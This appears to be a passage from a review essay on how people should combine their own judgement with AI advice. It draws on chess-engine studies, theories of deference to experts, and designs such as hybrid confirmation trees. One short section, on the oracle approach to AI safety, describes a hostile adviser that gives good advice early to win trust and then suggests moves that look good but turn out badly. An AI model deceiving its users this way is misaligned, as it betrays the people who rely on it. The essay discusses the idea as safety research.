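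The comparison covered 500,000 positions from real games, 100,000 at each of five ratings from 800 to 2400. The network played out the rest of the game 64 times after each suggested move, in the style of players at that rating. The tailored move did better than Stockfish's at every rating, by more than 2 percentage points for novices rated 800 but only about 0.3 points for very strong players rated 2400, who can usually find a good continuation to the engine's move.

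The same network chose the tailored moves and then simulated the human in the test. The simulation therefore shows how much tailoring would help if the network predicted human moves accurately, but not whether it does.

Tailoring assumes that the human will make all the later moves, which is wrong when the helper intervenes repeatedly. Narayanan and colleagues simulated whole games in which the helper stepped in whenever the expected gain exceeded a threshold. For players rated 800, tailored moves gave better results until the helper was making about half of the player's moves. For players rated 2400, Stockfish's moves were better once the helper was making more than about 5% of the player's moves. Stockfish's choices assume strong play afterward, which becomes likely when the helper makes enough of the moves.

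These crossover points correspond to the 90% threshold in the medical example. They also show that the adherence level at which the ideal plan becomes the best advice depends on how well the user plays on her own and how much damage her mistakes do.

Narayanan and colleagues also tested single suggestions with 20 human players, who each played on from 30 positions against a computer opponent of similar strength. The move before the starting position was Stockfish's choice in a third of the 600 games, the tailored move in another third, and a typical human move in the rest.

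For players rated below 2000, the tailored moves led to significantly better results than either alternative. Their advantage over Stockfish's move was more than 35 percentage points among the weakest players, but the study found no difference between the two among the strongest.

The 35-point advantage is weak evidence about ordinary games, because the researchers deliberately used positions where the network predicted that the tailored move would do at least 20 points better than either alternative. This was reasonable, since detecting the small average differences from the simulation could have taken tens of thousands of games. The experiment is good evidence that in some positions the objectively best move is a poor suggestion for a weaker player, but it does not show how common these positions are. The network also predicted a gap of at least 20 points for the strongest players, but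 none appeared, so it probably underestimated how well they would follow up Stockfish's moves.

The study also did not test whether players would accept a suggestion, because they had no choice and saw the board only after the move had been made. Players might accept a simple move more readily than a strange sacrifice, which would make tailoring more useful than the results suggest. But they might trust the helper less if they knew it was deliberately avoiding the best move.

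### When a few strong moves are enough

A suggestion can be worse than a tailored one and still be much better than what the player would have done alone. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) measured how much a cheat could gain by using an engine for only one or two moves in a game. Players get far more help in centaur chess, where they may consult an engine throughout.

Both sides in Keren's games were versions of Stockfish weakened to a rating of 1500, which is above beginner level. Only White received help, which came from full-strength Stockfish. A win counted as 1 point and a draw as half a point. Each method's average came from a million games.

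| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| One move at a random moment | 0.51 |
| Five moves at random moments | 0.59 |
| One well-timed move | 0.71 |
| Two well-timed moves | 0.82 |

The helper estimated how much a strong move would improve the final result if the weak player then carried on alone. It stepped in only if this gain was at least about as large as what it could expect from waiting. One move timed this way improved the result more than five moves given at random times.

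People would probably gain less than these engines did. In positions at move 30 where White's expected score was 0.75, the weakened engine went on to average 0.81, while human players of about the same rating averaged 0.64. Keren subtracts a typical difference of 0.08 and estimates that one well-timed move would raise a human player's score to about 0.63. The estimate is rough, but that is still a large gain from following the engine for a single move.

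Following only some of the model's steps works better in chess than in the medical example because many good chess moves have lasting benefits. A player who wins her opponent's queen keeps most of that advantage even if her later moves are ordinary. The new drug, by contrast, has almost no value without the matching follow-up. Before accepting one step of a plan, a user would want to know how much of its benefit would remain if she ignored the rest. An engine's evaluation of a position does not give her that information.

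Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, tries to measure how hard an engine's plan is to follow. For each move in the plan, he takes the gap between the best and second-best options, measured in hundredths of a pawn. The chance that a player finds the best one is

1 / (1 + e^(−gap/Δ₀)),

where Δ₀ is 10 for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. Multiplying these chances together gives the probability of finding the whole sequence, which Barthelemy converts into *entropy*. An entropy of 4 bits, for instance, corresponds to a chance of 1 in 16.

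Small differences in skill at each move have large effects over a sequence. If every gap is half a pawn, an expert has about a 99% chance of finding each best move and a beginner about 62%. Over eight moves, four by each side, the expert has a 95% chance of finding them all and the beginner 2%.

Barthelemy applied this measure to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. For beginners, the average entropy stayed between 6 and 7 bits throughout the game, which corresponds to a roughly 1% chance of finding the engine's next eight moves. In about 64% of the positions, neither side was ahead by as much as a pawn. Experts, too, were most likely to face a hard-to-follow sequence in these positions.

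The measure probably exaggerates the practical problem. A sequence has high entropy when the best and second-best moves are close in value, which is also when choosing the second-best move does the least damage. A beginner may have almost no chance of reproducing the engine's plan and still do nearly as well with a different one. Narayanan and colleagues use the expected result under the player's own later moves, which is a better guide to whether a suggestion will help her.

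### Partners built for weaker players

Some earlier work went further and designed engines to play alongside a weaker partner. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) set up games between teams of two, each with a strong engine and a weak one that imitated human players rated about 1100. Before every move, a coin toss decided which partner made it. This is like an adherence level of 50%, except that the strong engine takes the coin toss into account.

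The best of the new engines looked two turns ahead and considered every possible result of the coin flips. Its team scored 66.5% of the points against a team led by Leela, one of the strongest engines, although it scored only 14.0% against Leela in ordinary chess. The weaker engine was therefore the better partner, and anyone choosing between the two by testing each alone would have picked the wrong one.

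The new engine gained some of this advantage by steering the game towards positions where the other team's weak player was likely to blunder, rather than by helping its own partner. A doctor treating a patient has no opponent to trap, so the result may overstate what a compatible partner could achieve in medicine.

The new engines also depended on a good description of the partner. When Hamade and colleagues replaced the weak engine with imitations of 23 individual players, and gave the strong engine only a model of how people at similar ratings generally play, its team's median score was 53.3%. Engines designed for the original partner lost when paired with a weak partner of about the same strength but a very different style. Two users with equal skill may therefore need different advice. All the partners in these experiments were simulated, so the results don't show how real people would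 react to such an engine.

### Learning the whole strategy

Adjusted advice is designed to fit the user's existing habits. A user could instead learn enough of the model's strategy to continue it herself, sometimes without any explanation of why it works.

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested this with 1,155 people. Participants moved through a network of linked positions, and each link they followed added or subtracted points. They had ten moves and could see only the links that led from their current position. Always choosing the largest immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points early on to reach links worth 400 each, for a total of up to 2,650.

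Following only part of a plan is harmful in this task too. A player who accepted one or two of the losses and then went back to avoiding them would never reach the largest rewards.

The researchers created 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had learned the task by trial and error. From the second generation on, all the players were human. They saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's solution to a network, repeated it move by move, and then tried to solve the same network. After doing this with four networks, they solved new ones, and the next generation could learn from those solutions.

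Of the 600 people in the groups without machines, only one discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. People learned the strategy in every group that had started with machines. In 9 of those 15 groups, it lasted through all the later generations, after the machines had gone. Across those generations, people in the groups that had started with machines scored about 309 points more on average than people in the other groups.

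The learners could apply the strategy to networks they had never seen, so they had done more than memorise moves. About 30% to 50% of them also described the strategy in writing, although nobody had explained it to them. They had worked out a rule from opaque recommendations by carrying out complete solutions and seeing the results. A person who accepted only occasional moves from the machine would have had much less opportunity to do this.

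The conditions were favourable. Participants could see who had scored well, and 90% of the first people to learn from others chose a machine. Judges and doctors often can't see whose decisions turned out well. The researchers also removed the roughly 9% of networks where avoiding losses would have worked better, so learners never had to recognise an exception. Real strategies usually have exceptions, and someone who learned a rule by imitation may not know where it stops working.

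The strategy was short enough to state in a sentence. In pilot experiments, Brinkmann and colleagues found that people discovered simpler strategies without help, but could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of actions. Many of the plans that chess engines produce probably require such sequences.

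## When handing over the whole decision is rational

A user who can neither check a model's plan nor learn to continue it may do best to carry it out unchanged. The theory of information overlap describes situations in which the model alone does best, but the user needs a reason to think she is in one. Philosophers have long discussed the same difficulty with human experts.

### Choosing an adviser

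In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can justifiably trust one of two experts who disagree. She can't use her own opinions to judge between them, because she accepts that she lacks the necessary knowledge. John Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in an expert as blind. Goldman answers that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to believe that the expert's reasons are good. He lists five possible sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

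A novice can rarely judge the premises of an expert's argument, but Goldman thinks the novice can learn something from how two experts debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, the first is probably better informed. Speed and fluency are weaker signs, since a witness can be coached to show them. All of these signs are much less useful with language models, which can argue quickly and fluently for either side, as GPT-5.5 did in Park and colleagues' study.

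Agreement among advisers is good evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word. Agreement among ten copies of one model similarly adds little, and separate models trained on similar text may share many mistakes.

Appraisals and credentials have a different weakness: a model may be tested in conditions unlike those in which it is used. The chatbots in Bean and colleagues' trial, for example, did far better when given full written cases than when members of the public used them. As for interests, a user can find out who sells a model but can't easily find out what aims its training has given it.

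An opaque model can have a more thoroughly tested track record than a human expert, because a hospital can run it on thousands of old cases with known answers, far more than a consultant would sit through. Ferrario and colleagues argue that past performance can justify accepting a result even for people who can't see the reasons behind it. In their account, the relevant record is that of the whole process, including the person who uses the model and how she consults it. They also warn that little is known about how reliable such records remain when the model changes or its users learn. A record also can't cover outcomes that nobody observes, such as what jailed defendants would have done if released.

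### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Suppose the record shows that the model is better than the user at some kind of question. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, adapting Joseph Raz's account of political authority, holds that an authority's judgement should then *pre-empt* the user's own reasons. The user still has those reasons but does not weigh them against what the authority tells her. Likewise, a driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light without balancing her hurry against the risk of a fine. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains Zagzebski's view and argues against it.

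Raz's argument for pre-emption is based on track records. If a person gives an authority's view extra weight but still decides for herself, she will sometimes decide against it. She makes mistakes at the authority's rate when she follows its view and at her own higher rate when she doesn't, so she can do as well as the authority only by always following it. The hundred yes-or-no cases showed the same pattern for a user who can't tell good advice from bad.

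Zagzebski also describes an experiment in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red light flashes the rest of the time. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green on about 75% of trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time if their guesses are unrelated to the flashes.

Raz assumes that the person has no other relevant information. The two views give different answers when she does. Suppose a model is right about 90% of rashes of a certain kind, and the doctor using it is right about 75%. The model diagnoses a drug allergy, and the only other possibility is measles. The doctor knows that the patient's brother had measles last week. This is not in the file, and it is 20 times as likely if the patient has measles as if she has an allergy. Weighing all the evidence turns odds of 9 to 1 for an allergy into odds of 20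 to 9 for measles, a chance of about 69%. But on the pre-emption view, as long as the doctor thinks the model diagnoses these rashes better than she does, she should ignore the brother's illness and treat the allergy.

The doctor might have weaker evidence, such as knowing only of a measles case on the patient's street. If such a case were 3 times as likely when the patient has measles as when the patient has an allergy, an allergy would still be 75% likely. She would accept the model's diagnosis whether or not she weighed this evidence, but weighing it would give her more reason to keep the patient away from other people until a test came back.

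A defender of pre-emption can reply that the model is no authority on this patient, because it lacks a crucial fact. Zagzebski says something similar about a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour: the patient trusts the physician's authority less than her own belief that this is too many. Lackey objects that the patient can reach this conclusion only by comparing the advice with everything else she knows, which is just weighing evidence. Lackey also points out that always following an expert does not require pre-emption, since a person could treat the expert's word as evidence strong enough to outweigh the rest. And following the expert except when the advice is highly doubtful would do better than following the expert every time.

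Lackey is right about a person who weighs evidence well. But her improved policy works only if the user's doubts are a good guide to the model's mistakes, and the studies of overrides suggest they often aren't. A user who weighs her own reasons alongside the model's answer may also count the same evidence twice, which she can't do if she sets her reasons aside. Pre-emption is therefore easier to defend as a working rule for people who weigh evidence badly than as an account of what they ought to believe.

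Handing over the whole decision has a longer-term drawback, though. Lackey notes that someone who defers for years has no need to gather evidence or hear opposing views, and so has very little to go on if she later has to reject the authority.

Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers, whom a novice can choose partly for how clearly they explain and how well they listen. That may be reasonable with human experts, but it is risky with a language model, which can easily produce clear and attentive explanations even when its answer is wrong.

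### Preferring the adviser's decisions

The debate about pre-emption is about belief, but a user also has to act. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) define deferring to an adviser as preferring, for any decision, to use the adviser's opinions instead of one's own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney.

Let Eπ be the average outcome that the user expects by her own opinions. Let S be the strategy of taking whichever option looks best by the adviser's opinions, whatever those turn out to be. The condition, which Dorst and colleagues call *Value*, is that in every decision

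Eπ(S) ≥ Eπ(O) for each option O that she could choose herself.

They prove that this is equivalent to a principle about estimates, *Total Trust*. For any quantity X and any number t,

Eπ(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t,

where E(X) is the adviser's estimate. In words, if the user learned only that the adviser's estimate was at least t, her own estimate would be at least t as well. The same must hold for "at most". Neither version mentions the adviser's reasons, so a user can satisfy the condition with an opaque model if she knows enough about its record.

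Few advisers deserve this on every subject. *Local Trust*, an essay based on the same theory, gives the example of Alice, a forecaster whom the user trusts only about rain. Over 60 days, the essay's frequencies come to the following:

| Alice's chance of rain | Days | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 75% | 20 | 14 |
| 25% | 24 | 6 |
| 0% | 12 | 0 |

On her own, the user knows only that it rains on 40% of days. Suppose each day she can take a bet that wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't, which is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 72%. If she decides alone, she never bets and makes nothing. If Alice decides, Alice bets on the 24 days when her forecast is 75% or more, wins 18 times and loses 6, and the user ends $72 ahead.

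The user can do even better by combining Alice's forecast with what she knows about Alice. When Alice gives 75%, it rains only 70% of the time, so the user should bet only on the 4 days when Alice is certain. That leaves the user $112 ahead. She can therefore trust Alice enough to let her decide and still have something to add. An older principle, *Reflection*, would require the user to adopt Alice's 75% exactly. Dorst and colleagues reject it as a general account of deference because nobody can satisfy it with an adviser who might be unsure that its own opinions are the ones to trust.

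The opportunity to improve on Alice is narrow. For an even bet, or any other that breaks even outside 70% to 75%, combining gains nothing over letting her decide. Improving on her also requires knowing about the 14 days in 20. A user who overruled half of Alice's bets at random would end only $36 ahead on average.

Dorst and colleagues also prove that trusting an adviser's estimate of a quantity in this sense is equivalent to expecting it to be more accurate than your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy, except when the two estimates are sure to coincide. A measure is reasonable here if anyone who uses it expects their own estimate to do better than any other fixed number. Being more accurate on just one measure is not enough. Alice's average squared error is 0.146, against 0.240 for a user who always says 40%. If it had rained on 13 of the 20 days instead of 14, Alice would still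 be much more accurate on this measure, with an error of 0.154 against the user's 0.236. But letting Alice decide whether to take a bet that wins $26 or loses $74 would then lose $76 over the 60 days, while the user would have declined the bet.

The condition is strict because it covers every possible bet. A hospital that wants a model to make only one kind of decision, and knows how bad each kind of mistake is, can use a much weaker condition. It needs evidence that the model's choices in that decision turn out better than its doctors' choices.

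### Why no fixed rule for combining is always safe

The user could improve on Alice because she knew how Alice's forecasts turned out. Without a record like this, no general rule is safe in all circumstances, whether it averages the two probabilities or follows whoever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*.

The theorem applies when each party is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that the answer is yes in 75% of the cases to which the party gives a 75% chance of yes. A rule turns the parties' probabilities into a yes or a no, without using chance. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, it is less accurate than the least accurate party on some possible set of cases.

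Their method of proof gives a small example with 32 cases.

| Cases | User's probability of yes | Model's probability of yes | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 20% | Yes |
| 1 | 75% | 0% | No |
| 12 | 0% | 20% | No |
| 3 | 20% | 75% | Yes |
| 1 | 0% | 75% | No |
| 12 | 20% | 0% | No |

Both parties are calibrated. The user gives 75% to 4 cases, of which 3 are yes, and 20% to 15 cases, of which 3 are yes. The same is true of the model. Either party alone would get 28 of the 32 cases right by answering yes only when its probability was above 50%. But averaging the two probabilities gives less than 50% in every row, and so does using the more confident party's probability. Both rules therefore always answer no and get only 26 right.

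In the top half of the table, the combined answer and the model are each wrong 3 times, while the user is wrong once. In the bottom half, the combined answer is again wrong 3 times, but the user is wrong 3 times and the model once. Peng and colleagues show how to construct such halves for any rule that sometimes overrules the user and sometimes overrules the model. Across both halves together, the rule is wrong more often than either the user or the model.

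Someone with a record of these cases would notice that the answer is always yes when one party gives 75% and the other gives 20%, and could get all 32 right. But this would not work as a general rule, because the theorem guarantees another set of cases in which it fails. Calibration ensures that each party's probabilities are reliable when taken alone, but they may become unreliable once the other party's are known.

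The one exception is when a calibrated party is completely certain, giving exactly 0% or 100%. It is then always right, so following it can do no harm. A hospital could therefore let the model decide every case except those in which a doctor is certain that it is wrong, or the other way round. The guarantee does not hold if the party is only 95% confident or merely feels certain. Some participants who judged ages in Kovach and colleagues' experiment felt nearly certain but were wrong. Certainty is more believable when it comes from a check, such as following a highlighted route through a maze.

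The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that averaging usually fails. It also applies only to the accuracy of yes-or-no answers. If the goal is to give probabilities with a small squared error, averaging never does worse than the worse party. Peng and colleagues identify two ways around the theorem: independent errors, which nobody can generally ensure between a person and a model, or data on how the two behave together. A hospital with neither has good reason to choose one decision-maker and stick with it.

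### Advisers with other aims

The advisers discussed so far were at worst mistaken. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) consider one that may be hostile. They propose training two kinds of superhuman chess adviser, one to help the player win and one to make her lose, without telling her which she has.

Blind obedience can be rational even when the adviser is probably hostile. In the simplest example, a prize is behind one of N doors, and the adviser knows which. The player should follow the advice if the probability that the adviser is friendly exceeds 1/N. With 10 doors and a 15% chance of friendliness, following the advice wins the prize 15% of the time, compared with 10% for choosing at random. A hostile adviser does her little harm because she would probably have lost anyway. The same applies to a chess player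 in a nearly hopeless position, but not to one who is winning.

A long record of good results on minor decisions is also weaker evidence about a major one if the adviser might have a reason to behave differently. Miller and colleagues expect a hostile adviser to suggest moves that look good but turn out badly later, and it might give good advice at first to gain the player's confidence. A friendly adviser would then struggle to show that it is friendly, because a hostile one could say the same things.

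The model's preferences may also differ from the user's without being opposed to them. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) examines what a user can learn about this from recommendations alone. In their theory, a model may misunderstand which options are available, but it then picks the one it ranks highest among those it considers. They assume only that when options are added to a list, the model still considers every option it considered before.

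If a model recommends the bus from a short list and the train from a longer list that includes every option on the short one, it must rank the train above the bus, because it considered the bus both times. Kops and Tsakas prove that a consistent ranking can explain the recommendations if and only if such comparisons never form a cycle.

A model can pass this test even if its ranking differs from the user's. Suppose a travel assistant always overlooks flights, and the user likes trains best and flights least. Its choices between trains and buses may suit her perfectly even if it ranks flights first, and she wouldn't find out until an update made it consider flights. She can identify the whole ranking if the model's understanding preserves the relations between lists in both directions, but that is a strong assumption about a system she can't inspect.

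### Decisions that someone has to answer for

Handing over a decision can be good for the people it affects and bad for whoever hands it over. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, explain this by comparing each outcome with what the person would have decided alone. They focus particularly on *counterfactual misses*, bad decisions that would not have happened without the AI.

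Their opening example is the Cruise self-driving taxi. In September 2023, a report found that these taxis had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than comparable taxis with human drivers. About a week later, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet while pulling over. A human driver would not have made that mistake. The accident hardly changed the safety statistics, but California withdrew Cruise's licence, and its owner, General Motors, abandoned the project about a year later.

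Lehner and Yeo illustrate the calculation with invented figures for a radiologist. Of every 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer. The radiologist finds 145 of these cancers alone and 160 with a model, which also reduces her false alarms. The model helps her find 25 cancers she would have missed but causes her to miss 10 she would have found. Counting only health outcomes and their ordinary costs, the value per patient rises from 0.18 to 0.40.

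The hospital also takes blame for the model's mistakes. A missed cancer usually leads to a review, and in this example reviewers trace 80% of the 10 extra misses to the model. The hospital loses 30 for each one they trace. Hardly anyone investigates a correct diagnosis, so the hospital gets credit for only 1% of the 25 extra finds. After these and some smaller effects, the value to the hospital is 0.152, below the 0.18 it had without the model.

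The result depends heavily on the invented penalty. With a penalty of 26 instead of 30, the hospital would gain slightly from using the model. But the imbalance between blame and credit is plausible, and hindsight makes it worse because experts tend to believe they would not have made the mistake themselves. Lehner and Yeo also find that blame often harms institutions most when the person and the model complement each other well. Frequent disagreement creates more chances to correct mistakes, but also more mistakes that someone can blame on the model.

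People can also follow a model to avoid blame. The bail judges Albright studied seem to have followed lenient recommendations partly because they expected less blame if the decision turned out badly. A hospital or court can therefore change how often people hand over decisions by changing who is held responsible for the result, without changing the model.

### Centaur chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that outplay them. Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments were open to people, programs, and *centaurs*, teams in which a person consulted programs and then chose the move. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that centaurs consistently took first place, although the programs were already better than any human. The players attributed much of their success to knowing where their program was weak.

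An analysis of the moves gave less clear results. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later and stronger engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 freestyle performances and almost as many computer-only performances from the same years. Freestyle players accounted for 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move. But they held just under half of the top places when performances were ranked by the average size of mistakes. The tournament victories are good evidence that some centaurs outplayed the programs they faced, but not that adding a person generally improved the play.

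Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* describes the person's role in human-engine teams as often being to decide which program to follow when several disagreed, rather than to exercise chess judgement in the usual sense. The post adds that engines have for years been too strong for it to make sense for a person to do this, and that software now makes the choice. One such system combined up to ten AI players and did better than AlphaZero, one of the strongest engines, did alone.

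Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines, suggests that people can now add little to an engine's choices. In a Lichess forum discussion, *ELO rating*, one user reports that the 33rd world championship of the International Correspondence Chess Federation, which began in 2022, had produced 126 draws and no wins. The same user counts 136 draws and one win in the 2024 candidates' tournament, and attributes the one loss to a player choosing a move outside the engine's top five. These counts come from the forum user, not the federation. Another user argues that people still matter, especially in the opening, and cites wins in the qualifying rounds.

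Even if the counts are right, the draws can't show whether the people contribute anything, because two perfect players would probably draw every game too, and every entrant has both a human and an engine. These events lack a comparison with an engine that plays the same opponents unattended. One forum user suggests entering the competition and playing whatever Stockfish recommends after three minutes, and predicts that every game would be a draw.

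Shoresh and Loewenstein tested the potential for complementarity in chess simulations. They paired Maia, a network that imitates strong amateur players, with a version of the engine Leela. When the two suggested different moves, a "manager" program chose between them. The team played against Stockfish, scoring 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw.

| Who chose the move | Average score |
|---|---|
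| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| A much stronger chess engine as manager | 0.50 |
| A manager trained on the team's results | 0.54 |
| A manager that could simulate the rest of the game | 0.80 |

The trained manager received only the position, not the two suggested moves, and was not given the rules of chess. It still did better than the expert engine, which evaluated each move as if the engine itself would play the rest of the game. Information about when each partner tends to do well was more useful here than greater chess expertise.

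Maia and Leela were about equally strong in these games, unlike a person and a far better model. Shoresh and Loewenstein also tested three stronger versions of Leela. Both managers slightly outperformed Leela alone with the first version, but neither did with the next two. The simulating manager still made large gains with those two, but no real player could copy it because it had advance access to the opponent's reply to each move. It also rarely chose the weaker partner's move, so the potential gain came from a few decisive positions that the other managers could not identify.

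## Ways to combine judgements without requiring understanding

The managers in those chess simulations had to work out which partner to trust in each position. Hospitals and firms can avoid this by deciding in advance who answers first, who sees what and who has the final say. The results still depend on how often people and the model are right, but nobody has to assess the model's reasons for a particular answer.

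### A second person to break ties

In a *hybrid confirmation tree*, one person and the model judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing either answer, and her answer is final.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compare this procedure with ordinary advice. Suppose that each person is right with probability p and the model with probability a, and that their errors are independent. The tree can reach the right answer in three ways. The first person and the model may both be right, which has probability pa. The first person may be right and the model wrong, with the second person siding with the first, which has probability p(1 − a)p. Or the first person may be wrong and the model right, with the second person siding with the model, which has probability (1 − p)ap. The total is

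p² + 2ap(1 − p).

With ordinary advice, a user who accepts right advice at rate h and wrong advice at rate f is right with probability

pa + p(1 − a)(1 − f) + (1 − p)ah.

The tree replaces both h and 1 − f with p, so the second person must be good at the task but need not be good at judging advice. If people are right 70% of the time and the model 85%, the tree is right 84.7% of the time, compared with about 79.6% for an advised user with h = 0.5 and f = 0.3.

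The tree overrules the model only when two people independently disagree with it. If each person is right 70% of the time, these overrides are right more often than wrong as long as the model's accuracy is below about 84.5%, while a more accurate model would do best alone.

*Beyond AI advice* tests the procedure on ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The researchers simulated the tree by pairing people who had judged the same case without advice, and nobody in these studies used one.

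| Task | Gain over ordinary advice (points) | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 6.7 | 49% |
| Predicting rearrest | 5.8 | 38% |
| Skin cancer, first study | 4.7 | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | 4.6 | 42% |
| Skin cancer, second study | 3.3 | 33% |
| False news headlines | 3.0 | 48% |
| Colon lesions, experts | 2.2 | 20% |
| Book reviews | 2.2 | 22% |
| Colon lesions, non-experts | 1.1 | 25% |
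| Beer reviews | 0.3 | 30% |

The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27), but more than 60% of the cases came from the rearrest study. The plain average of the ten gains is 3.4 points, and four of the ten intervals include zero. The tree also used 20 to 49 extra human judgements per 100 cases, so part of its advantage comes from more human work.

When advised users disagreed with the model, they accepted only 34% of its right answers but rejected 80% of its wrong ones. The tree's second person sided with the model in 71% of the cases where it was right, but against it in only 47% of the cases where it was wrong. In the example of the hundred yes-or-no cases, these rates would give an advised user a score of 76.5 and the tree about 82.5, compared with the model's 85.

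The 47% is well below what we would see if errors were independent, presumably because cases that mislead a model are often hard for people too. When the model was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than advised users. An institution that keeps people involved mainly to catch a model's rare but dangerous mistakes might therefore prefer ordinary advice, even if the tree is right more often overall.

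The tree also fails when people are barely better than chance, because the second person then breaks ties little better than a coin toss would. On the fake hotel reviews, participants who saw the model's answer and its accuracy did 6 points better than the tree.

The tree's accuracy depends on who breaks the ties. In the five studies where the same people worked with and without advice, the researchers divided them into three groups by their unaided accuracy. When a member of the weakest group judged first and a member of the strongest broke ties, the tree was 17 points more accurate than the first person would have been with advice. With a weak tie-breaker, it was slightly less accurate than a person with advice. A hospital could therefore let junior doctors judge first and call a senior doctor when they disagree with the AI. But the senior doctor would know that the case was disputed, which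 might affect her judgement, and the simulations could not test this.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares a majority vote of three people with a tree that replaces one of them with a model. The replacement improves accuracy if the model is more accurate than the average person, and it reduced the number of human judgements by 28% to 44% across six data sets. If errors are independent and people are right 70% of the time, the tree is more accurate than both the three-person vote and the model alone when the model's accuracy is between 70% and about 84.5%. This range shrinks as people's and the model's answers become more correlated, and disappears when they are nearly identical.

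### Recommendations that allow for the user's response

A designer can also keep the model as an ordinary adviser but change what it recommends. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) let an algorithm recommend yes or no, or make no recommendation. Like Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's adjusted advice, their design accounts for what the user will do. A recommendation changes the outcome only if the user would otherwise have decided differently and is willing to follow it. The algorithm should therefore recommend whatever works best in those cases, which may differ from what works best across all cases.

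In one experiment, 1,083 people each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Participants saw each applicant's intended role, while the algorithm received only a personality type from A to E. All the engineers were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone who made the best use of either the role or the personality type alone would be right 76% of the time.

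| Algorithm | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Right decisions with its help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Reject | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Triage | Reject | Silent | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | Reject | Silent | Hire | Reject | 80.1% |
| Complementary | Reject | Hire | Hire | Reject | 81.6% |

The predictive algorithm gives the best answer for each type as a whole. Three of the five type E applicants were good, so it recommends hiring them. The complementary algorithm is based only on applicants for the other roles, because it assumes that people will hire engineers whatever it recommends. Most of the type E applicants for those roles were bad, so it recommends rejecting the type. If a company had followed it automatically, it would have been right only 72% of the time, compared with 76% for the predictive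 algorithm. But it was more useful to people, who mostly overrode it for engineers. With its help, they did better than they or the best algorithm could have done alone.

Letting the algorithm stay silent in some cases helped less than the theory suggests. A perfectly rational person would have made only one mistake in 25 with the complementary triage algorithm, but participants did no better with it than with the complementary algorithm, which never stays silent. When deciding alone, they tended to hire good and bad applicants in rough proportion to how common each was, like the people who guessed at the flashing lights in Zagzebski's example.

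Participants did not need to know why a personality type predicted success, but they did need to understand what the algorithm was recommending. Of the 961 who received recommendations, 376 got at least one question about their algorithm wrong. The differences between algorithms were larger among those who answered everything correctly, while the results for the others were noisy and mostly not statistically significant. The interface also showed exactly which types the algorithm would recommend hiring and described the whole applicant pool, and users of a medical model would rarely have so much information.

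McLaughlin and Spiess propose designing such recommendations for a real workplace by learning from people's unaided mistakes. For each type of case, the designer checks whether people would have done better by reversing their past decisions. All type D applicants were good, but participants without an algorithm rejected about a third of them, so a recommendation to hire that type could only help. Where reversals would not help on average, the algorithm gives no recommendation. This policy is the safest if users are at least as willing to follow a recommendation when their own judgement is wrong as when it is right, and if having the algorithm does not worsen the decisions they make themselves.

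The method requires outcomes for both choices, but a bail court doesn't know what the people it jails would have done if released. It also depends on how selectively users follow the algorithm's advice, which can't be learned from records of unaided decisions. The same records from the experiment led to the triage, predictive or complementary algorithm, depending on what was assumed about compliance.

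A designer could instead try several algorithms at random and choose the most successful recommendation for each type. In this experiment, that would have led to the triage algorithm, which did 2.8 points worse than the complementary one. The method relies on people responding to a recommendation the same way whatever the algorithm recommends in other cases, and they apparently didn't.

### A shorter list of options

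A model can remove the options it rates poorly and make the person choose from the rest, instead of recommending one action. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game about fighting wildfires, in which 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds. At each step, the system blocked some of the burning tiles, and the player had to choose one of the others.

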